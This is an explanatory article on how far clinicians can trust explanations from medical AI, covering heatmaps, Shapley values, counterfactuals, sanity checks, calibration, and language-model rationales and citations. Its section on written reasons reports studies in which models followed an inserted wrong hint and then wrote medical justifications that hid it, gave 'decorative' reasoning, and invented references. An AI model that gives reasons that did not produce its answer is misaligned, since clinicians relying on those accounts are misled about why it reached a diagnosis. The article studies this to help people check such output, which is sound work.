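Shapley values measure how much each factor contributes to the model's output, not whether it causes the disease. Angina's 40 points don't mean that treating the angina would lower the patient's risk by 40 points. In the pneumonia model, a faithful calculation would give asthma a negative value, even though intensive care lowered the death rate.

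### Heatmaps

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient for each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. These maps are often noisy, and radiology software commonly uses Grad-CAM, which produces smoother ones.

Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer holds a stack of small grids, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first works out how strongly the score for the diagnosis depends on each grid, by averaging the gradient over the grid's cells. It then combines the grids:

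heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

A₁ is the first grid and α₁ is its average gradient. Finally, the software stretches the combined grid over the scan. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid often has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The smooth edge of the coloured area comes from this stretching, not from the outline of anything in the body.

The radiologist learns roughly where the influential region is, but not what the model responded to within it. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so she doesn't see evidence against the diagnosis. Eigen-CAM, a related method, doesn't use the diagnosis in its calculation, so if a model finds an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, Eigen-CAM gives the same map for both.

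An interpretable model can produce a map without a separate explanation method. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) divides each chest X-ray into 64 squares and scores each square on its own for 14 labels, such as pneumonia or a fracture. For each label, the model averages the 64 scores and converts the average to a probability. The map shows squares that count towards a finding in red and squares that count against it in blue, so it displays the actual calculation.

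This model had an average AUC of 0.907 on ten of the labels, compared with 0.908 for the same kind of network applied to the whole image. On all 14 labels, the averages were 0.902 and 0.911, and the patch model was noticeably worse at detecting pneumonia. The patch model cannot combine signs from distant parts of the image, such as an enlarged heart and shadows in both lungs, which together suggest congestion. Like other heatmaps, its map doesn't show what within a square raised the score, and it can't isolate a shortcut that affects the whole image.

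### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the patient's data that would reverse the result. The software searches for the altered record closest to the real one that falls on the other side of the decision threshold. The doctor might read that the result would have been "low risk" if the systolic blood pressure had been 138 instead of 150. For a mammogram, she might see an altered image that the model classifies as low risk, in which the lesion is smaller and smoother. The altered skin photographs in the audit by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues were counterfactuals of this kind.

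When the explanation is meant to guide care, the search must hold age and past illnesses fixed. Patients can't change either, so a counterfactual that changes them is useless to the patient. Age also predicts many diseases so strongly that an unrestricted search would often change it first and never try changing blood pressure. Related entries must change together, because a record with a new weight and the old body-mass index describes an impossible patient. An auditor, however, may want to change the factors that a doctor would hold fixed. For example, a result that reverses when only the patient's sex changes warrants investigation.

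A counterfactual, the smallest change that would alter the result, gives some idea of how close the patient is to the threshold. But which change is smallest depends on how the developer compares unlike quantities, such as 12 points of blood pressure and one unit of cholesterol, and a different comparison can lead to a different explanation. If several changes are about equally small, showing only one makes that factor look more decisive than it is.

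Like Shapley values, counterfactuals describe the model, not the patient's body. The model learned from patients who happened to have lower blood pressure, and they may have differed from this patient in other ways, so the doctor can't use the counterfactual to predict what a blood-pressure drug would achieve. An unrestricted search on the pneumonia model might find that it would have rated a patient low-risk if he also had asthma.

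### Similar cases and named clinical signs

Doctors often reason from earlier cases, and software can support this by retrieving past patients whose data produce a similar pattern inside the model. A radiologist might see five earlier scans with their confirmed diagnoses. If four of the five lesions turned out to be harmless and the model classified the new one as malignant, she has a reason to look again. But the software doesn't show how the scans are similar. Two X-rays may produce similar patterns because they were taken with the same portable machine. The earlier cases also have to come from a population like the patient's.

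Prototype models build the comparison into the prediction. During training, the model learns a set of typical image regions for each diagnosis, and it scores a new image by its similarity to them. The explanation shows a region of the new scan beside the prototype it resembles. These models can be difficult to train. Wienholt and colleagues tried two published designs on their chest X-rays with the default settings. One stayed close to chance, and the other made meaningful predictions for only a few of the 14 labels. Better settings might have helped, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a design that works on one kind of image will work on another.

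Another kind of interpretable model first predicts named clinical signs and then derives the diagnosis from them. For a lung nodule, it might estimate the probability of a spiculated (spiky) margin and of rapid growth, then combine these in a short formula. The treating clinician can check the signs against the patient. If the model gives a 90% probability of a spiculated margin and she sees a smooth one, she knows which step to doubt. In many designs, she can also correct the sign and see how the diagnosis changes.

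Building such a model usually requires training images on which experts have marked the signs. The sign scores can carry hidden information. If developers train both steps together for diagnostic accuracy, the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 for "spiculated margin" may encode something about the scanner, and the formula will use it. The explanation also omits any sign that nobody named, even if it would have helped.

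TCAV can test whether a named sign matters to an existing black-box model's diagnosis. As Durak and colleagues describe it, the analyst collects images with and without the sign, finds the direction inside the network that separates them, and calculates the share of cases in which a shift in that direction raises the score for the diagnosis. Because the result covers many patients, it is more useful for an audit than at the bedside.

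### Repeating the explanation and randomising the model

The easiest test is to run the explanation again. LIME and sampled Shapley values use random draws, so two runs on the same patient and model can produce different lists of factors. If the first few factors change between runs, the software needs more samples. The tester should also change the patient's data by an amount too small to matter, such as raising the heart rate from 81 to 82. If the model's output stays almost the same, the explanation should too.

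*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which LIME and SHAP were unstable and a developer could manipulate them to make a biased model look fair. A hospital should therefore repeat the stability test itself and not accept a vendor's examples. Passing the test proves little, however, because software that put age at the top of every list would be perfectly stable.

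A more demanding test is to destroy what the model has learned and check whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this with several heatmap methods on networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until every layer was random. After each step, they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original.

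Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps from the ruined networks as from the trained ones. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a model or training data. A crisp outline of the right organ can therefore look plausible even if it doesn't show what the network used to reach its diagnosis.

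Integrated gradients is a method that multiplies each pixel's value by an averaged gradient. After the researchers randomised the weights in several blocks of the network, a viewer could still recognise the photographed bird in the method's map, because the multiplication carries the object's shape into the map whatever the gradients are. But the map no longer showed correctly which pixels counted for and against the result. When the researchers took positive and negative signs into account, its correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

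Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. The maps from Guided Backpropagation still marked most of each digit, as though its shape had mattered. The same test could be run in medicine by training a model on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its heatmaps look like those of a model trained on the correct diagnoses, the method explains nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis.

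Whether a method passes the test can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, and the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer either one. When a picture contains a single object, a map of that object may look right for both a trained and an untrained network because there is nothing else to mark. Chest X-rays all share the same ribs and heart shadow, so developers should run the test on the kind of scan the model will receive.

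Researchers still use the test, and sometimes read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new, non-medical image classifier, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. The change shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a map could do so and still mark the wrong region. The test can therefore rule out a method but can't show that its maps are correct. It also requires access to the model's weights, so hospitals usually need the vendor to run it.

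### Deleting the highlighted evidence

If an explanation is faithful, removing the evidence it highlights should change the output more than removing something else. For a health record, the tester replaces the top factor with a typical value and notes how far the risk moves, then does the same with a factor from the bottom of the list. For an image, she covers the highlighted region and compares the effect with that of covering random regions of the same size. Swapping side markers between COVID-19 X-rays was a test of this type. The reverse test keeps only the highlighted region and checks whether it alone restores the model's output.

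*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports the reverse test on chest X-rays, using a score that is higher when the retained parts of the image preserve more of the model's prediction. The best method, a variant of integrated gradients, scored 0.735. Grad-CAM, the most familiar kind of heatmap, scored 0.594, so on this measure a radiologist would have learned less about the model from it than from randomly chosen parts of the image, which scored 0.683.

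The paper advises caution with the score because it contradicted both a second measure and the researchers' visual impression that Grad-CAM's maps were more focused. The visual impression is a weak objection because it concerns how plausible the maps look. The conflict with the second measure is more serious, though flaws in the test may partly explain it. An X-ray with most of its area removed looks unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone. Random pixels from across the scan may preserve its general appearance better than one compact region does.

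Retraining the model without the highlighted features avoids this problem, because the new model learns to make predictions without them. But Krishna and colleagues point out that people often use post hoc explanations when they have no access to the model. A retrained model can also rely on a substitute feature, as the pneumonia model could with wheezing. It is more practical to replace the highlighted features with something realistic, such as the corresponding area from another patient's X-ray, and to repeat the test with several replacements.

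### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* explains that heatmaps are meant to let a physician check whether a model focuses on the same areas she would. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten common findings on chest X-rays, and all seven did worse. According to Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, the team concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a glaucoma study, describes a benchmark of seven methods on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM performed best but still differed significantly from the human standard.

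In 2026, Wienholt and colleagues used the same collection of outlined X-rays, with a test set of 668 images from 500 patients. Their hit rate is the share of cases in which the brightest point of the map lies inside the radiologists' outline. The figures for the human reader come from Saporta and colleagues.

| Finding | Grad-CAM | Patch model | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.972 |
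| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.510 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.308 | 0.372 | 0.718 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.195 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| Tubes and other devices | 0.272 | 0.668 | 0.933 |
| Average of all ten findings | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.814 |

Grad-CAM's brightest point was therefore outside the outline in more than 60% of cases. It matched the radiologist on consolidation, where radiologists often miss the outline. The patch model's lead on collapsed lungs is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 0.50 to 1.00. The ranking also depends on the measure. Wienholt and colleagues measured how much of the highlighted area overlapped with the outline, including only findings that were present and that the map had marked. On that measure, a Grad-CAM variant called Grad-CAM++ scored 0.238 and the patch model 0.164.

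Explanation methods have performed poorly on mammograms as well as chest X-rays. Durak and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the marked lesion in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM, 35% for Eigen-CAM and 30% for Grad-CAM++.

A low hit rate doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. Wienholt and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which a model detects fractures only by the letter on the X-ray, because every training image with a fracture had an "R" and every other one had an "L". One explanation method correctly highlights the letter and never hits a fracture. Another highlights random pieces of bone and sometimes hits a fracture by luck, so it scores better even though it reveals nothing about the model.

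With enlarged hearts, for example, radiologists outline the whole heart, but a model may need only its edges to judge the size, so a map can be faithful and still not match the radiologists' outline. In one X-ray where the model wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, the maps from all four methods the researchers compared missed the lung and highlighted a chest tube, the shortcut described in the first section.

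Comparing a map with outlines tests the map's faithfulness if the tester first establishes what the model uses. She can replace the lesion with healthy tissue from another scan and see how the output changes. If the probability of disease drops sharply, the model relied on the lesion, and a map that doesn't mark it is wrong. If the probability hardly changes, a map that marks the lesion is suspect.

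### When two methods disagree

Two explanation methods often explain the same result differently, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which factors appeared at the top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the result. Almost all thought the numerical values from different methods could not be compared.

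Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The following invented lists for one heart-attack result show how four of them work.

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Angina (raises risk) | Age (raises risk) |
| 2 | Age (raises risk) | Angina (raises risk) |
| 3 | Irregular heartbeat (raises risk) | Cholesterol (raises risk) |
| 4 | Blood pressure (raises risk) | Blood pressure (lowers risk) |
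| 5 | Smoking (raises risk) | Kidney function (raises risk) |

Three of the five factors appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.6. Only blood pressure has the same position in both, which makes rank agreement 0.2. Angina and age have the same direction in both lists, so sign agreement is 0.4. No factor matches in both position and direction, so signed rank agreement is 0.

The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to models for criminal risk, credit, news articles and photographs. On a neural network that predicted criminal risk from only seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for several of the people in the data. Disagreement was generally stronger with more factors and with more complex models. Random variation can't account for much of the disagreement, because the researchers ran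 the sampling methods until more samples made no real difference, or with far more samples than usual. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that worked with single pixels showed almost no correlation (0.001). None of the data were medical, but health records commonly have many more than seven factors.

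Methods can disagree even when all are faithful. In the example with angina and age, Shapley values give angina 40 points and age 20. A method that removes one factor at a time from the complete record gives angina 50 points (70% to 20%) and age 30 (70% to 40%). Methods can also disagree about whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. Suppose the risk a model predicts rises with blood pressure up to 180 and then falls slightly. For a patient at 190, a Shapley value may show that blood pressure raises the risk compared with other patients, while the gradient shows that a further small increase would lower it. A doctor who sees only "raises" on one screen and "lowers" on another can't tell that both describe the model correctly, so the software should state what each method measures.

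In other cases at least one explanation is wrong, and people have no good way to decide which. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Durak and colleagues warn clinicians against choosing the explanation that fits their own view of the case. If one heatmap marks a mass in the lung and another marks the edge of the image, they recommend that clinicians look at the model's validation data, report the conflict to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and judge the case independently. The deletion test, applied to the mass and the edge in turn, can sometimes show which region the model relied on.

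*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests that developers train the model so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare clinicians some confusion. However, two methods that agree can both be unfaithful, and developers who train for agreement can no longer use it as independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### How critical-care clinicians reacted to disagreement

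Clinicians may be less troubled than data scientists when explanation methods disagree. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024. The researchers showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. Each alert came with the three main factors behind the prediction, according to two explanation methods.

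For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the other method didn't list it. For the second patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently. Neither conflict greatly concerned the participants, as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision.

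This is reasonable for an alert that mainly sends someone to the bedside. A nurse who is going to examine the patient anyway is little affected if the software lists the wrong vital sign. Twelve participants said the explanation should prompt a review of the patient and be weighed against everything else known about the case. One senior doctor would trust such a tool to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. A wrong explanation would probably matter more for a diagnosis that leads directly to surgery or chemotherapy.

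In the interviews, a senior neonatal doctor found one method more sensible because it fitted what the doctor already believed, a habit that Durak and colleagues warn against. Twelve of the 14 interviewees said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust.

Rahman and colleagues chose correct alerts to find out whether clinicians would reject a good prediction because of a poor explanation. Their study therefore can't show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians notice a false alert, or whether clinicians would ignore the conflict in that case too. To test this, researchers would have to mix false alerts with correct ones and record what clinicians do. They would also need to check whether explanation methods disagree more often when the model is wrong, because otherwise disagreement wouldn't be a sign of error.

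## Written reasons and citations from language models

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write out reasons for its diagnosis. It generates them the same way it generates the diagnosis, by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. LIME, Shapley values and heatmaps all measure something about a model, however imperfectly, but written reasons are only more output. They can make a convincing case for a diagnosis even if the evidence they list had no effect on it.

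In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out steps before its answer, so the steps can influence the answer, whereas reasons written after the answer can't have influenced it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats the two as separate forms of explanation.

A clinician who wants to check a language model's explanation can compare the stated facts with the patient's record and look up the cited sources to see whether they exist and support the claims. But checking whether the stated reasons produced the answer requires an experiment on the model.

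### Facts from the record

Suppose a model suggests that a breathless patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and cites recent knee surgery, a fast heart rate and a swollen calf. If nobody recorded a swollen calf, the model made it up. Such inventions, usually called hallucinations, are hard to notice because they tend to be findings a doctor would expect with that disease. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which covers a February 2025 meeting of clinicians, regulators and developers, warns that even experienced reviewers may miss them.

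Developers can reduce hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of trusted documents and the model writes its answer from the results. SmartGuideline, a tool of this kind examined at the workshop, answers clinicians' questions from British guidelines. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while GPT-4o without the guidelines produced 6 in 80. With 333 tests, SmartGuideline's true rate could still be almost 1%. It also failed to answer 35 questions (10.5%) even though the information was in its documents. GPT-4o had no such failures.

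Workshop participants pointed out that missing information can do as much harm as invented information, and this also applies to written rationales. A doctor who looks up each stated finding will catch invented calf swelling, but won't notice that the rationale leaves out the patient's fever unless she also reads the record herself.

### Sources that exist and sources that support the claim

Language models often invent references when they can't search for them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. In 55.4% of responses, the title the model gave matched no paper in any of four large indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%,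 but it declined about half the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were invented.

A language model may cite a real paper that does not support its claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that three models gave while answering biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. The remaining 15.9% cited the wrong paper, although a second judge put that share at 10.6%. Some disagreement is unavoidable because, as *MedCite* (2025) notes, medical experts may also differ on how far a document supports a statement.

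*When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* and found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the models retrieved documents. A source must also suit the patient. A guideline for adults may fully support a model's claim but be the wrong one to use for a child.

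In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch family doctors described checking a model's answers by relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling, rereading the answer, asking further questions and considering whether its sources were reliable. These checks can miss errors, because a reputable source may not contain the claim the model attributes to it, and further questions only produce more text from the same model.

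### Whether the reasons produced the answer

Researchers test whether a language model's written reasons produced its answer by changing the input in a known way. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasons mention the change.

The simplest change is to add a hint. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer.

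| Model | Correct on the original questions | Chose the wrong option after the hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost none |

Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't surprising for models trained to follow instructions to follow an explicit hint. More seriously, most explanations gave medical reasons for the wrong option and didn't mention the hint. In a hospital, a referral letter that says "probably migraine" could have the same effect. A doctor who then read a rationale citing only symptoms would think the model had independently confirmed the referring doctor's suspicion.

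Other cues had little effect. When three worked examples all had option B as the correct answer, the models wrongly chose B on the next question in only 1% or 2% of cases. A hospital therefore needs to test the kinds of cues found in its own records.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and a hint might work by changing how much weight the model gives to real symptoms. This is a good reason not to call every such explanation false, but the doctor still doesn't learn that the diagnosis would have been different without the letter.

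Researchers can also remove the evidence a model cites for its answer. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the words in the question that each step relied on, then blanked out one quotation at a time and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a similar test of six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's MedGemma, on 150 questions from the same collection. Removing a cited concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases.

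These figures probably underestimate how much the cited evidence matters. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and large cavities in his white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. If the researchers remove the description of either the hair or the blood cells, the other finding still points to that diagnosis, so the answer doesn't change even if the model used both. Permutation importance has the same weakness with creatinine and urea.

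Redundant clues may also explain why, in Bolla and colleagues' study, removing a concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones. Models are more often right on easy questions, which may contain several clues to the same disease, so removing one may not change the answer. A model that is unsure may also change its answer by chance when it runs again, and this would count as evidence that the removed concept mattered. Bolla and colleagues instead interpret the difference as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

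A second model that gives the same diagnosis doesn't confirm the first model's reasons. In the study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, though different wording for the same finding may account for part of the gap.

A third test changes a clinical detail in a question and checks whether the model's reasons take account of it. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reversed the severity of a condition, negated a finding or changed the patient's age or sex. In one question about preventing acute mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic", but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute illness and recommended the same drug. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually not a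 mistake. The results below cover the 11 models whose reasons the researchers could examine. Two of the four figures were obtained by subtraction.

| | Answer changed | Answer did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned the new detail | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasons did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

When the answer changed, the models mentioned the new detail in their reasons only about one time in seven. The 72.9% is harder to interpret, because a good explanation may omit a change of age that doesn't affect the diagnosis. But two further tests suggest that the written steps had little influence on the answers. Deleting, reordering or altering steps before the model continued hardly affected its accuracy, and most models did about as well when they answered without writing any steps.

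Xu and colleagues call such reasons decorative, meaning that they don't drive the answer. Decorative reasons can still be a sound argument for the diagnosis, which a doctor can assess as she would a textbook passage, but they don't explain why the model suggested it. The 11 models were small by current standards and answered multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not apply to larger models that write about real patients. More capable models don't necessarily give more faithful reasons, though. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared how much each concept in a medical question affected the answer with how important the explanations made it seem. GPT-3.5's explanations were moderately faithful, and those of the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less so.

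*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Across 3,033 combinations of hospital cases and models, the score for written reasoning was always close to the score for diagnosis, and the paper argues that this rules out superficial pattern matching. However, the reasoning score depended on how well the text matched an expert panel's reasoning, so it tested plausibility. A model that reached the right diagnosis by a shortcut and then wrote a standard justification would score well on both.

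### Citations and the decisions of 46 physicians

Even if a model's written rationale played no part in producing its answer, the citations could help a doctor decide whether to accept that answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians from 21 countries working in dermatology. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer of a retrieval tool based on the model Llama-4 Scout, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

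The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The reported counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better on these questions by always accepting its answer. They accepted 64.3% of the AI's good corrections (relative AI reliance) and kept 64.6% of their own right answers when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance).

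Both averages conceal large differences between answers with and without a citation that the physician judged supportive.

| | At least one supportive citation | No supportive citation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians had some reason to trust supported answers. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But these percentages mean that 11 of the AI's 24 wrong answers had apparent support. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians had trouble telling a passage about the right disease or drug from one that establishes the answer.

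The study doesn't show that the citations caused these differences. Every answer came with citations, and the researchers compared answers by how physicians rated those citations, without assigning supportive citations at random. Physicians already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have been more likely both to rate a citation as supportive and to switch. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so part of the overall gain may come from reconsidering alone.

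### When supportive citations help on balance

Suppose the differences were entirely due to the citations. A supportive citation would then raise the chance that a physician accepts a good correction by 42.9 percentage points, and lower the chance that she keeps a right answer against bad advice by 57.2 points. If A is the number of cases in which the AI is right and the physician wrong, and B is the number in which the physician is right and the AI wrong, citations help on balance when

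0.429 × A > 0.572 × B, or A / B > 1.33

In the study, A was 171 and B was 48, a ratio of about 3.6. If every answer had a supportive citation, rather than none, the physicians would make about 73 more good corrections but also abandon about 27 more right answers. The net gain would be 46 right decisions out of 736, or about 6 percentage points.

The ratio depends on who uses the tool, so the same display could help a junior doctor and harm a specialist. A minus B equals the number of cases the AI gets right minus the number the physician gets right working alone, so A can exceed B only if the AI is more accurate than the physician. Suppose a specialist is right in 90 of 100 cases, the AI is right in 80, and both are wrong in 4. Then A is 6 and B is 16. Supportive citations would lead the specialist to correct between 2 and 3 more wrong answers and abandon about 9 right ones.

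The figure of 1.33 is imprecise because the estimated loss comes from only 48 decisions. A rough calculation that treats the decisions as independent gives a 95% range of about 0.8 to 2.3. The 1.33 figure is also based on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If abandoning a right answer did twice as much harm as missing a good correction, A would have to be at least 2.7 times B.

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to measure the effect directly by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or merely concern the same topic. The experiment would also include answers without citations.

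### Checking one written rationale

For the patient with the suspected embolism, the doctor should write down her own diagnosis before reading the model's answer, so she can later tell whether it changed her mind. She should then look up the surgery, heart rate and calf findings in the patient's record, and read the rest of the record for evidence against an embolism.

Next she opens each source, finds the passage meant to support the claim, and checks whether it favours an embolism over the most likely alternative, such as pneumonia. A sentence saying that embolisms cause breathlessness doesn't favour either, because pneumonia causes it too. Software can make this step easier by splitting the answer into single claims and linking each to a passage, as in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. That paper cites a randomised study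 in which such links raised clinicians' trust, but higher trust is useful only if clinicians still reject wrong answers.

The last checks need access to the model. If the referral letter says "probably embolism", she can delete the phrase and rerun the model, then restore the phrase, change an important finding, and run it again. She should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

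| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each stated finding | The invented calf swelling | A fever that the rationale leaves out |
| Read the rest of the record | The omitted fever | Findings that nobody recorded |
| Find the supporting passage in each source | Invented papers and passages that only match the topic | Better evidence that the model didn't cite |
| Rerun without the referring doctor's suggestion | A diagnosis that depends on the letter | Cues that nobody thought to remove |
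| Rerun with an important finding changed | Reasons that still describe the old finding | A finding whose effect other clues conceal |

If the diagnosis disappears when she deletes the phrase from the letter, the patient may still have an embolism, but the model's answer no longer counts as an independent second opinion supporting that diagnosis. She should then decide whether to order a scan based on the findings she has confirmed. Few doctors have time to rerun the model for every patient, so the hospital's informatics team could run this test on a sample of past cases before the software goes into use and after each change of model. The treating doctor would still need to check the record and the sources herself.

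## Judging how far to trust the result for one patient

A doctor needs both a local explanation, which shows what moved the model's output for one patient, and a confidence measure, which shows how often results like that one are right. If she reads that angina and age raised a patient's risk to 96%, she still doesn't know whether 96% results are usually right. Even if she knows that three quarters of them are, she can't tell without an explanation whether this one came from a mistyped blood pressure. In a Greek survey that Liu and colleagues reviewed, medical staff and students rated information about certainty as very important, particularly when their own diagnosis conflicted with the AI's.

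### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. To check this, a hospital can take the model's results for its own recent patients with known final diagnoses and sort them into bands by predicted probability. It compares the average probability in each band with the percentage of results that were correct. Suppose the top band contains 200 results with an average predicted probability of 96%, but only 150 of them, or 75%, were correct. The 95% confidence interval for the observed frequency runs from about 69% to 80%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 21-point gap. If the band had only 20 results and 15 were correct, the interval would run from 53% to 89%, and the hospital would know that the model was overconfident but not by how much.

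The hospital needs a final diagnosis for every patient in the sample. If doctors order follow-up tests only after high results, they will miss some disease in the low bands, and those bands will look better calibrated than they are.

Developers often report one number for all the bands, the expected calibration error. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), an evaluation of cancer models, describes it as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of samples in each band. If the hospital has another 800 results with a gap of 2 points, the error is (200 × 21 + 800 × 2) / 1,000 = 5.8 points. A doctor looking at a 96% result needs to know about the 21-point gap in its band, because the overall error can look acceptable despite it.

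A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 13% of patients are ill, a model that gives every patient a probability of 13% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), reflects both calibration and how well the model separates the two groups. This model would score 0.113, while one that gave every ill patient 100% and every healthy patient 0% would score 0.

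To correct the probabilities, the hospital can fit a simple formula to its own results:

corrected log odds = a + b × original log odds

A value of b below 1 makes the model's probabilities less extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.35, a stated 96% becomes 75% and a stated 80% becomes 62%. The hospital should fit the formula on one group of patients and test it on another. The correction leaves patients in the same order of risk, so it doesn't make the model any better at separating the ill from the healthy. It can still change who gets treated. If the treatment threshold is 70%, for example, a patient whose probability drops from 80% to 62% would fall below it.

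Calibration drifts when the patients change. Suppose a corrected probability of 75% is accurate at a hospital where 13% of patients are ill, and the same software is used at a hospital where 2% are ill. If the disease looks the same at both, the odds fall by a factor of about 7, from 3:1 to 0.41:1, and the true probability is 29%. Lowering a by 2 would correct this. A new scanner, a different laboratory test or a change in which patients doctors refer can also upset calibration, often in ways that changing a alone can't correct.

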